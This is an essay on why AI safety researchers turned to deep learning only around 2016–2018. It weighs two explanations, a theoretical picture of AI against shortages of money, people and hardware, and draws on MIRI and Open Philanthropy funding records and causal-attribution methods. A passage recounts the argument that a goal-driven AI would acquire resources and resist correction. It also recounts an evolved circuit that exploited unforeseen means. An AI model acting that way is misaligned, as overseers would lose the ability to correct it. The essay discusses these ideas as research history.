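# Framing or resources? Testing two explanations of AI safety's late turn to deep learning

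## The two explanations of the late turn

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm that their makers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes accidents as harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. Many people in the field care most about the most severe harms. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the term "AI existential safety" for preventing AI risks as grave as human extinction, and most of the researchers in this history had that aim. The subject has since grown, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on testing systems, on the risk of losing control of them and on verifying that they work as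 specified.

Most of this work now concerns deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI. Instead of writing rules for a task, programmers set up a neural network, made of layers of many simple processing units, and feed it examples. When the network makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units to improve the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might detect faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without programmers specifying them.

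Deep learning began to transform AI in 2012, but safety researchers kept working mainly with logic, decision theory and philosophical argument until about 2016. Many of them then started to work on or with deep neural networks. Most accounts place this turn between 2016 and 2018. One explanation for the delay is that the researchers' picture of advanced AI made neural networks look like the wrong thing to study. The other is that they had too little money, too few people with the right skills and too little access to computing.

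### The groups and the dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, under another name in 2000, and it moved from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and its staff worked mostly on broad questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started in 2015, had about one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made AI safety a focus area in 2016,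 according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and became the field's dominant funder. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The rise of deep learning is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet, a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. On 23 December 2014, MIRI released a research agenda, which it announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda's topics included decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and the design of agents that accept correction. A revised version was titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the name for the whole programme of research on logic, probability and decision theory for idealised agents.

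In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat one of the world's best Go players. That June Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". MIRI added a machine-learning agenda alongside its older one the same year. In June 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and others published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Christiano had argued for working on the alignment of AI built with known methods. In the paper's experiments, people compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the agent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of events in the field up to June 2026, traces a line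 from *Concrete Problems* through this paper to reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train language models.

Nearly four years passed between AlexNet and *Concrete Problems*, and nearly five between AlexNet and the experiments with human preferences.

### The framing explanation

Framing means the picture of advanced AI as a utility-maximising agent, and the resulting view of which problems and methods were worthwhile. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. An agent that maximises expected utility weights those numbers by probability and takes the action with the highest average. AI risk researchers adopted this picture in the 2000s, when, as Burden et al. point out, AI research at large was moving the same way.

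Several steps connect this picture to the delay. If advanced AI is an agent of this kind, then almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and resist correction, since both help it reach that goal. A capable agent may also find means that its designers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the original version of MIRI's agenda, illustrated this with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. A genetic algorithm that had to produce an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate the radio. Testing is therefore not enough where a single failure could be catastrophic, and Soares and Fallenstein held it "crucial that the theory come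 first" for such systems.

In MIRI's statement of its approach (2015), Nate Soares proposed looking for problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible, nobody could write the program, because nobody knew how to make a machine find "diamond" inside its own model of the world and keep the concept when that model changed. On this view, deep learning was a tool for a different class of problem, where people already knew a solution that would work with unlimited computing power and needed a practical one. Soares called such problems important for making AI more capable but "lower-priority" for aligning it. AlexNet and its successors could therefore keep succeeding without giving anyone at MIRI a reason to change course.

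Self-modification shows how the picture leads to proving theorems. Suppose an agent can build a smarter successor and hand control to it. The step may be irreversible, so the agent needs very high confidence that the successor will pursue the same goals. It cannot work out everything the successor would do, because then the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general argument, and the most secure kind is a proof. Suppose also that the successor acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and that the parent also reasons in T. The parent then has to rely on the principle that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So if T proved the principle for every φ, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1.

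Soares and Fallenstein listed this "Löbian obstacle" among their open problems. They granted that practical agents would reason with probabilities as well as proofs, but replied that many of the same obstacles arise in early probabilistic versions of logic. On this view, the difficulty lies in the foundations, and only mathematics can remove it. No neural network in 2014 designed its own successors, so an experiment on one would have seemed irrelevant.

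The strongest form of the explanation includes the claim that more money would have produced more theorems. Soares's 2015 statement offers some support for this. MIRI had three researchers at the time, and Soares wrote that the approach could "scale up dramatically" because it had already produced a very large number of open problems. The statement was a fundraising text, and plans for money that has not arrived are weak evidence of how people would spend it. Still, the plan was for more of the same work. The taste behind it also lasted, since a later MIRI web page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, expresses a preference for an equation that defines general intelligence over an impressive but "poorly-understood code kludge".

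### The resource explanation

Work on the Löbian obstacle is also attractive because it needs little more than a whiteboard. A resource constraint is a shortage of money, skilled people, computing power or model access that rules out work a group would otherwise do. Those who favour the resource explanation hold that safety researchers did theory because it was the work their resources allowed.

AI safety had little money in 2014. AI Impacts put spending that year at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI, and part of that went to strategy rather than technical research. The same analysis used a very rough figure of $300,000 a year for a safety researcher at a technology company, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the field's entire budget would have paid for just under six people. AI Impacts also estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit post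 for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much after the move. A non-profit that wanted machine-learning specialists therefore had to compete with company salaries or find people willing to forgo them.

Few deep learning researchers were willing to work on safety. The memoir *Diary of a Doomer* reports that after AlexNet, the press asked Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, about the dangers of AI, and all three played them down. It also reports that most AI researchers did not want to hear about the subject. In the talk *AGI Safety*, a speaker at the research organisation FAR AI similarly recalled that researchers who even raised the prospect of human-level AI could expect to be dismissed. At least early on, this shortage of people probably mattered more than a shortage of hardware. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, which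 even MIRI could have bought, but MIRI could not easily have hired someone who knew how to use them and also took the risk seriously.

A group without such people cannot run informative experiments on neural networks, so its members take up problems that mathematicians can work on with the resources they have, and they come to describe those problems as the important ones. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to "tractable" topics, where progress could begin at once. If the resource explanation is right, they chose those topics partly because of what a handful of mathematicians were able to do.

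Then funding grew, and so did experimental work. AI Impacts estimated that spending on AI safety rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme in the field. The human-preferences paper came from OpenAI and DeepMind, which had plenty of engineers and hardware, rather than from MIRI or FHI. However, the spending figures exaggerate the growth in research, because several key people moved from non-profits and universities to the companies, where they cost far more to employ. The companies also brought in people with a different view of AI, so the framing explanation could also fit the timing.

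### Other causes, and what depends on the answer

At least three other causes may have contributed. Many researchers doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI. *What just happened?*, whose writer joined OpenAI in 2021, reports that even in 2019 almost nobody at DeepMind except its co-founder Shane Legg had sympathy for a forecast of about six years. Some feared that work on neural networks would speed up AI without making it safer. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to tools specifically for aligned systems because they worried that powerful AI might arrive long before the means to use it safely. Others thought theory was neglected. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda left out program verification, which they considered absolutely crucial, mainly because plenty of people already worked on it.

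Each of these can be a common cause, a third factor that influences both framing and resources, or one of them and the turn, and so can mislead a comparison. For example, a researcher who expects neural networks to achieve little has good reason to prefer a picture of AI that does not depend on how anyone builds it, and no reason to raise money for graphics cards or recruit machine-learning engineers. An observer would find the abstract picture, the lack of equipment and the late turn together, and might blame either of the first two for the third when the doubt produced all of them. A change of mind about deep learning could also be enough to move someone. *Diary of a Doomer* describes how its writer had thought real AI was probably a century away, revised this to a couple of decades, and resolved the same afternoon to join a deep learning group. This is one person's recollection, but neither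 a grant nor an argument about utility functions played any part in the decision.

For researchers who believed that theory was neglected, the success of neural networks was a reason not to work on them. As more people moved into deep learning after 2012, the case for working on something else grew stronger.

The two explanations matter in practice because they call for different remedies. If framing held the field back, a donor who doubled the budget would get twice as much of the same research. The donor would do more good by funding rival programmes, recruiting people who do not share the framing, and asking outside critics to examine the assumptions. If resources held the field back, criticism would not help, because the researchers would already know which experiments they were missing. They would need salaries, hardware and colleagues. AI Impacts faced a choice of this sort in 2017,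 when MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in the field. The recommendation was to develop senior researchers within the AI community who could take the *Concrete Problems* agenda forward. That would have supplied both missing skills and a different outlook, which is sensible if one cannot tell the causes apart, but success would not have shown which of the two had been lacking.

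A wrong diagnosis does more harm today than it did then. The leading network of 2012 needed only two graphics cards, whereas developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An independent group that doesn't work on such systems may be overlooking their relevance, or it may lack the resources to work on them.

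## How to date the turn and judge whether it was late

The estimate of a four- or five-year gap between AlexNet and safety research on neural networks depends on which event marks the end of the gap. It could be the first agenda that addresses machine-learning systems, the first safety experiment on a deep network, or the year in which such work makes up most of the field's papers or involves most of its researchers. The choice affects how plausible each explanation looks. Writing an agenda requires a few knowledgeable people and no equipment, so a shortage of computing cannot explain why nobody wrote one sooner. An experiment requires engineers and hardware, and reaching a majority of researchers requires years of hiring, so both can come late even if researchers in the field have already changed their minds.

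### Four dates

On a generous reading, the first agenda dates from 2015. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, list two reviews from that year: "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems" by Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Both discuss machine learning, though the second also covers law and economics. If either counts, the first agenda came between two and three years after AlexNet. The first agenda devoted entirely to machine learning, with problems ready for experiments, was *Concrete Problems* in June 2016.

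The clearest early experiment on a deep network is the human-preferences paper, which came another year later, in June 2017. The speaker in *AGI Safety* dates the shift from theoretical to concrete problems to 2016, because that is when leading AI developers started safety teams and academic interest grew. Teams form before they have results, so it makes sense that this date is earlier than the experiment.

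Nobody seems to have published the yearly share of safety papers that concern neural networks, so we have to infer the third date. Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical safety papers in their data. All but FHI worked mainly within machine learning, which suggests that papers on neural networks were in the majority by 2019 at the latest. But a paper's affiliation is a rough guide to its method, since some of CHAI's papers are mathematics about idealised agents.

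The date for researchers is the least certain of the four. Most researchers had probably not turned by the start of 2017, when DeepMind and OpenAI employed only a handful of them and MIRI's agenda was still the largest. Counting researchers by organisation would not settle the year, because an organisation's specialism may have changed. OpenAI's safety researchers now work on language models, but they began with agents that learn by trial and error.

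### What the datasets count

Riedel and Deibel made the most careful attempt to list the field's papers. They asked 17 organisations with some focus on safety for their output, and added papers from existing reviews, including the annual reviews that a writer called Larks has produced since 2016 to help donors compare charities. Their database has about 360 formal works by those organisations from 2016 to 2020, where coverage is nearly complete, and about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, where coverage is patchy.

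The database is still a poor way to date the turn. Its coverage is nearly complete only from 2016, so it gives no reliable picture of earlier years. Riedel and Deibel also divide the papers only into technical work and "meta" work, such as forecasting and governance, so a proof about idealised agents and a test of a neural network both count as technical. Larks's reviews start in 2016 too and group work by organisation, so they don't separate these two kinds of technical work either.

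The database is public, so someone could sort its technical papers by method, but publication habits would distort the result. In late 2018 MIRI began keeping its research private by default, which would have raised the share of machine-learning papers even if every researcher in the field had carried on with the same work. Riedel and Deibel's dating rule has the opposite effect, making theory look more recent than it was. They date a paper by its formal publication once it has one, so "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, counts as work of 2020.

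For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) expanded Riedel and Deibel's database with other papers and with posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm then divided the texts into five groups. After skimming the groups, the researchers labelled them agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment in their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022).

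They found most of the field's seminal work in the foundations group, which remained largely disconnected from the more applied research on agents and tools. This fits the usual story, in which theory came first and separate work developed alongside it. It also suggests that the turn came more from new work than from theorists extending their results to neural networks. But the groups can't show when most of the work had turned to deep learning, because they sort papers by subject rather than method. A paper on aligning agents may contain a theorem or an experiment on a neural network.

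### Where the field ends

Riedel and Deibel include a paper only if concern about transformative AI, meaning AI with enormous effects on society, motivated it, and leave out papers that someone would probably have written anyway. They grant that judging motives is subjective, but they needed a rule like this because far too many papers are relevant to safety to include them all. Their example is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

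This rule sorts work by motive, so it keeps nearly all of the theory and drops much of the work on neural networks, which makes the delay look longer. Few people work on decision theory for superhuman agents unless they worry about such agents, but any company that sells an image classifier has a reason to study how it fails.

Without the rule, there may be hardly any delay. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in December 2013, just over a year after AlexNet, and others followed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that security topics gained ground in AI research from the mid-2010s, and they link this to interest in adversarial attacks. Safety researchers today often treat adversarial examples as part of their field, and *AGI Safety* has robustness as one of its four main research directions.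 If this work counts as safety research, the first safety experiments on deep networks came before MIRI's agenda.

Even so, the narrower definition suits the question better, because framing and resources are both explanations of why people who worried about extreme risks did not work on neural networks. Szegedy's paper shows that the experiments were possible in 2013 and that researchers with other motives were doing them, but it does not show that the people worried about extreme risks had turned to deep learning by then.

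Small changes to what counts as safety research can also reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 formal technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Across all organisations the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82, and with web content included the number rose from 125 to 161. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar decline in preprints and suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite, and ran it on the AI section of a large preprint server. When they included everything that scored above 75%, the decline became rapid growth.

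The problem remains when the reading is automated. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers and collected the roughly 8,000 that cite at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, then confidently classed about 3,000 of those as AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, but it begins after the turn. A different threshold could have added or removed thousands of papers, far more than the whole field produced during the turn.

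### Late compared with what

Measuring the delay from AlexNet sets a harsh standard, because very few people in AI changed direction in 2012 or 2013. Even computer vision, where AlexNet had won, took several years to change. The researcher Jordi Pont-Tuset used titles to count deep-learning papers at the main vision conferences. At CVPR, the largest, these made up 0.85% of papers in 2013, 3.70% in 2014, 14.45% in 2015 and 23.48% in 2016. This method misses papers that used a neural network without naming it in the title, so the true shares were higher, but the steep rise came in 2015.

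Machine learning as a whole changed at about the same time. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) traces competing outlooks in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Bayesian outlook, which treats learning as the updating of probabilities, dominated from about 2006 to 2015, and neural networks were on the rise only from roughly 2015. Deep learning was the most popular subject area for papers and talks at the 2016 conference, according to the Royal Society's *Machine learning in 2016* (2016).

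Broader counts give lower shares. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) covered about 134,000 preprints in computer science and statistical machine learning. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together, and a paper counted as deep learning if its abstract scored highly on either of two groups containing terms such as "neural network". Deep learning's share was 3% before 2012 and 15% afterwards. But much of computer science has little use for neural networks, so this is a lenient standard for judging a field concerned with advanced AI. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) looked only at abstracts in the AI section of the same preprint server, and found that neural networks overtook rival machine-learning methods after 2012. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that deep learning's share of papers in its own AI data had quadrupled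 since 2012.

The safety field has no comparable series, but the CVPR rates allow a rough comparison. If the field had ten technical researchers in 2014, that year's rate of 3.7% gives an expected 0.37 researchers working on deep learning, so a count of zero would be weak evidence that the field was late. If it had twenty in 2016, when the rate was 23.48%, between four and five would have been working on deep learning. That is about as many safety researchers as DeepMind and OpenAI employed at the end of that year. Not all of those employees ran experiments, and the CVPR rates are shares of titles rather than people, but by this comparison the safety field was roughly on time.

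The field's growth, however, makes this benchmark overstate how quickly established researchers switched to deep learning. Klinger and colleagues found that 94% of the AI papers in their collection, which ends in August 2020, appeared after 2012. People who entered the field after AlexNet, and never had to abandon another method, therefore account for much of the rise in deep learning's share. A small community of theorists that took on few newcomers would lag behind the benchmark even if its members were as open-minded as other researchers.

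A fairer comparison is with people who already had careers in 2012. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active in leading machine-learning venues during the decade before AlexNet. Those with earlier success or places in established teams adapted more slowly, and most researchers moved only a moderate distance from their previous work. These people had relevant skills, and many must have had adequate funding. Some of the safety field's delay may therefore come from specialists' ordinary reluctance to give up what they are good at, rather than from beliefs about utility-maximising agents or a lack of money. But MIRI had little standing in machine learning to protect, so by the same pattern it should have found switching to deep learning easier than a successful statistics professor did.

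There is also a case for holding safety researchers to a stricter standard than everyone else. They wanted to prepare for advanced AI before it arrived, so they should have noticed an important method sooner than the average conference author, and keeping pace with computer vision would not be enough. By this standard they were late, but by closer to two or three years than five, because few observers could have been confident about deep learning before 2014.

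### Reinforcement learning as a detour

Much of the early safety work on neural networks, including the human-preferences paper, used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. One objection to the usual dates is that this work was a detour that left fewer people to study supervised and self-supervised learning. Supervised learning trains a network on labelled examples. Self-supervised learning, which produced today's language models, trains a network to predict, for example, the next word of a text.

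If only work on language models counts, the turn came later. The first experiment was in 2019, when a group at OpenAI used human preferences to train a language model. That is two years later than under the broader definition and almost seven years after AlexNet. Most papers would then have been about language models, and most researchers working on them, only in the 2020s. By 2022, Kirchner and colleagues had identified tool alignment as a separate group of research, typically about large language models.

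Taken literally, the objection fails, because deep reinforcement learning uses deep networks. Safety researchers were also not alone in choosing reinforcement learning. Hao found that mentions of it in AI abstracts rose quickly after AlphaGo, and OpenAI concentrated on it at first. The objection therefore makes the turn later relative to AlexNet, but not relative to what other AI researchers were doing in 2016 and 2017.

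It is stronger as a point about framing. An agent that learns to maximise reward closely resembles one that maximises utility, so a researcher could move from one to the other without giving up the older picture of advanced AI. Someone who did so in 2017 had gained engineers and hardware while keeping much of the framing. If the turn is the move to neural networks of any kind, it could happen without researchers first giving up the framing.

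## How framing and resources act together and on each other

Asking how much of the delay was due to framing and how much to resources assumes that the delay can be divided between them. There may be no single correct division if the two obstacles made each other worse, or if either alone would have been enough to cause the delay. They may also have caused each other, so that part of the effect of one is also an effect of the other.

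### Why "half and half" can mislead

In two hypothetical worlds, the safety field turns to deep learning six years after AlexNet if framing and the resource constraint are both present, and two years after it if neither is. If only one of these obstacles is present, the delay is three years in the first world and five in the second, regardless of which obstacle it is.

Removing framing alone therefore shortens the delay by three years in world one, but by only one year in world two. World one might arise if each obstacle kept people from working around the other. Researchers who want to run experiments but have no hardware can borrow some, and researchers with idle hardware may try a neural network out of curiosity, but those with neither the interest nor the hardware will do nothing for a long time. In world two, either obstacle can nearly stop the work by itself, so removing only one achieves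 little.

Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. It equals the delay with both obstacles, minus the delay with each one alone, plus the delay with neither. That is 6 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 years in world one and 6 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −2 years in world two. It would be zero if each obstacle added the same number of years whether or not the other was present.

In both worlds the obstacles together add four years. One way to share these out is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Add the causes one at a time, note how much each changes the outcome when it joins, and average over every possible order. With two causes there are only two orders. If d is the delay, F is framing and R is the resource constraint, framing's share is

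½ [d(F) − d(neither)] + ½ [d(F and R) − d(R)].

In world one, framing adds one year if it comes first and three if it comes second. In world two the reverse is true, so framing averages two years in both worlds. The same calculation gives the resource constraint two years in each.

The table adds three more worlds, with all figures in years.

| Invented world | Delay with neither obstacle | Delay with one | Delay with both | Saved by removing one | Shapley share of each |
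|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each obstacle harmless alone | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| World one | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| No interaction | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| World two | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Either obstacle enough alone | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The bottom row shows overdetermination, where either cause alone would have produced the whole outcome. Removing only framing would not have changed the outcome in that row, but framing still gets half the credit.

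A verdict of "half framing, half resources" fits every row. Persuading researchers to drop the framing would have saved two years only where the two obstacles don't interact, though a donor might infer that saving from the verdict alone. Shapley's rule shares this problem with any rule that treats equal causes equally and divides up exactly four years, because the two obstacles have equal effects in each of these worlds and so must get two years each. To say what would have happened without the framing, a historian needs to know the delay with the resource constraint alone, but only the delay with both was ever observed.

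Another way to get percentages is to compare many groups and calculate how much of the variation in their dates goes with framing and how much with money. As *Diversity and its causes* recounts, the biologist Richard Lewontin objected to similar calculations about genes and environments, arguing that the shares depend on which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled. Likewise, if every safety group in a sample were poor, money could not explain any of the differences between them, and framing would seem to matter more than it did. If they all shared one framing but had different budgets, the result would be the opposite. The field had so few groups in 2014 that adding or dropping one could change the percentages a great deal.

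### Mediators and common causes

The invented worlds treat framing and resources as independent, but one may affect the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to draw such relationships, with a point for each variable and arrows between them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines an arrow from A to B as the claim that B's expected value or probability would have been different if A had been different.

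A simple diagram of the late turn has one arrow from framing to the turn and another from resources to the turn. Adding an arrow from framing to resources makes resources a mediator, a step through which framing has part of its effect. Framing then has a direct effect when researchers ignore neural networks they had the resources to study, and an indirect effect when their picture of AI discourages the donors or specialists they would need. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables someone has observed, as *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* points out for molecules in a cell. If a historian adds hiring to the diagram as a step between framing and the turn, some of the direct effect becomes indirect.

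Suppose that framing alone caused the shortage, because donors would fund the field generously if the field had a different picture of AI. Removing framing then removes both obstacles and saves four years in either world. A donor who supplies the money but leaves the framing alone saves three years in world one and one year in world two. The Shapley calculation uses the same delays as before, so it still attributes half the delay to each obstacle.

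Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, proposed a method that deals with mediation and interaction together. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that examining them separately gives inaccurate estimates when the same variable is involved in both. In world one, his method divides framing's four years into three parts. Framing would add one year even with ample money, the shortage it causes would add one year even among people without the framing, and the other two years arise because framing both causes the shortage and makes it more harmful. In world two, the three parts are three, three and minus two years. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the part due to both mediation and interaction can be informative, though analysts often treat it as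 a nuisance. Here that part determines whether a donor can achieve much with money alone.

Even without interaction, there is more than one way to assign credit. Suppose that framing affects the turn only through funding. A group has $3 million less than the average, its framing accounts for $2 million of the gap, and each missing million adds a year of delay. Bucur (2025) compares three ways of dividing the effect in a chain like this one:

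- If only direct effects count, funding gets all three years.
- If framing and funding split the years that pass through both, framing gets one year and funding two.
- If the root cause gets the credit, framing gets two years and funding one.

The facts are the same each time, and so are the effects of changing the framing or the funding. People who disagree about which was to blame may therefore differ only in how they count each one's contribution.

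To isolate the effect of framing, one should control for a common cause, such as doubt that deep learning would lead to general AI, by comparing groups that had similar doubts. But if framing reduces funding, then funding is a mediator, and comparing groups with similar budgets hides the part of framing's effect that comes from reduced funding. This comparison can also create a spurious difference. A group that raised an average budget despite a framing that most donors disliked probably had some other advantage, such as unusually able staff, and that advantage may have led it to turn to deep learning earlier.

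### Turning a circle into a chain

Resources may also affect framing, since a group that can afford only theorists may come to see theory as the right work. The two arrows then form a cycle, which Pearl's standard diagrams do not allow. The usual solution is to draw each variable separately at each time. *Causal Diagrams* describes a pattern in which an earlier value of Y affects A, and A affects a later value of Y. Similarly, framing in 2012 may affect funding in 2013, which may affect framing in 2014. This chain has no cycle, and a historian can examine each link by asking whether donors in 2013 responded to what researchers had written in 2012, and whether researchers thought differently in 2014 because of what they had been able to afford.

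The links are still hard to measure. Funding in 2013 mediates the effect of the 2012 framing on the date of the turn, but it also affects both the 2014 framing and that date. Holding funding constant therefore hides part of the 2012 framing's effect, while failing to do so distorts the estimate for the 2014 framing. *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations* warns that simple regression is biased in such loops and that more sophisticated methods are required. Those methods generally need many cases and regular measurements, but the safety field had only a handful of groups that occasionally published an agenda. Records of particular decisions are more useful here, and the best-documented link is from MIRI's framing to its funding.

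### How MIRI's framing affected its funding

The link goes back at least to 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff later helped run Open Philanthropy, decided not to recommend MIRI to donors. Holden Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, objected that MIRI seemed to assume advanced AI would have a utility function. He thought the default picture should be a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one without acting on it. Framing was only one of the reasons for the decision, as Karnofsky also saw signs that MIRI was ineffective as an organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, accepted some of the criticism of its past competence.

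In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript, shows how much they disagreed. Karnofsky complained that the discussion presumed an AI that people would give a utility function and switch on. Steinhardt worried that talk of rational agents relied on strong assumptions about what AI would look like, and Yudkowsky answered that the assumptions were mainstream. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had "lost", though he thought better of newer deep networks, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". According to the agreed summary that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt considered logical approaches unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, while Yudkowsky held that safe AI would need a transparent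 utility function.

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt and Amodei were among its technical advisers. That year Open Philanthropy reviewed five recent MIRI results with help from its advisers and eight outside academics. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

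The decision gives a rough idea of how much the reservations cost MIRI. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $1 million a year less, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. The framing does not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers also thought MIRI had made little progress on its own terms. Some of the reasons for giving anything also came from MIRI's unusual outlook. Open Philanthropy valued a diversity of approaches, wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, and expected traditional funders to neglect this kind of research.

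MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable but stood by the work. Two of the papers the reviewers had found unimportant led directly to "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI considered this result more significant but had not yet published it.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a personal assessment of the agenda after studying it for about 100 hours. Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. The most promising alternative was to train AI on human examples and feedback, which suited the machine learning of the time. Much of Dewey's remaining confidence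 in agent foundations came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble existing systems. Dewey's view of the agenda thus depended on a forecast about deep learning, as the advisers' view had in 2016.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that MIRI wanted the kind of understanding that Bayesian theory provides for machine learning, not code that had been proved safe. His reason was that developers would find it very hard to improvise ways of directing a system's reasoning late in a project. Dewey and Soares agreed that understanding mattered but disagreed about whether theories of idealised agents would supply it for the systems people were likely to build.

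Dewey also said that MIRI could expand its theoretical work with more money, but that technical safety research generally required significant staff time as well. If Dewey was right, a donor in 2017 could fund additional theoretical work more easily than additional experiments.

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more than doubling its annual grant. It was still sceptical of the research but gave two main reasons for the increase. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's logical induction result very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Neither reason involved a change in MIRI's framing. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the annual $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate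 of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

Framing clearly affected how much money MIRI received, but this could have delayed the turn only if more money would have led to work on deep learning. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that an annual budget of $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and that MIRI would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions. Those plans don't suggest a large experimental programme, though what MIRI did when its income rose is better evidence. Moreover, Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant after *Concrete Problems* had appeared, so only earlier decisions, such as GiveWell's in 2012, could have contributed to the original delay.

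For the field as a whole, the funder's doubts may even have made the turn come sooner. Four of the funder's technical advisers co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and the funder had expressed interest in funding work on that agenda. jefftk (2017) reports in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* that Amodei believed researchers could do the most valuable safety work in the same way as any other machine learning work. The advisers therefore had their own framing, which favoured spending money on neural networks.

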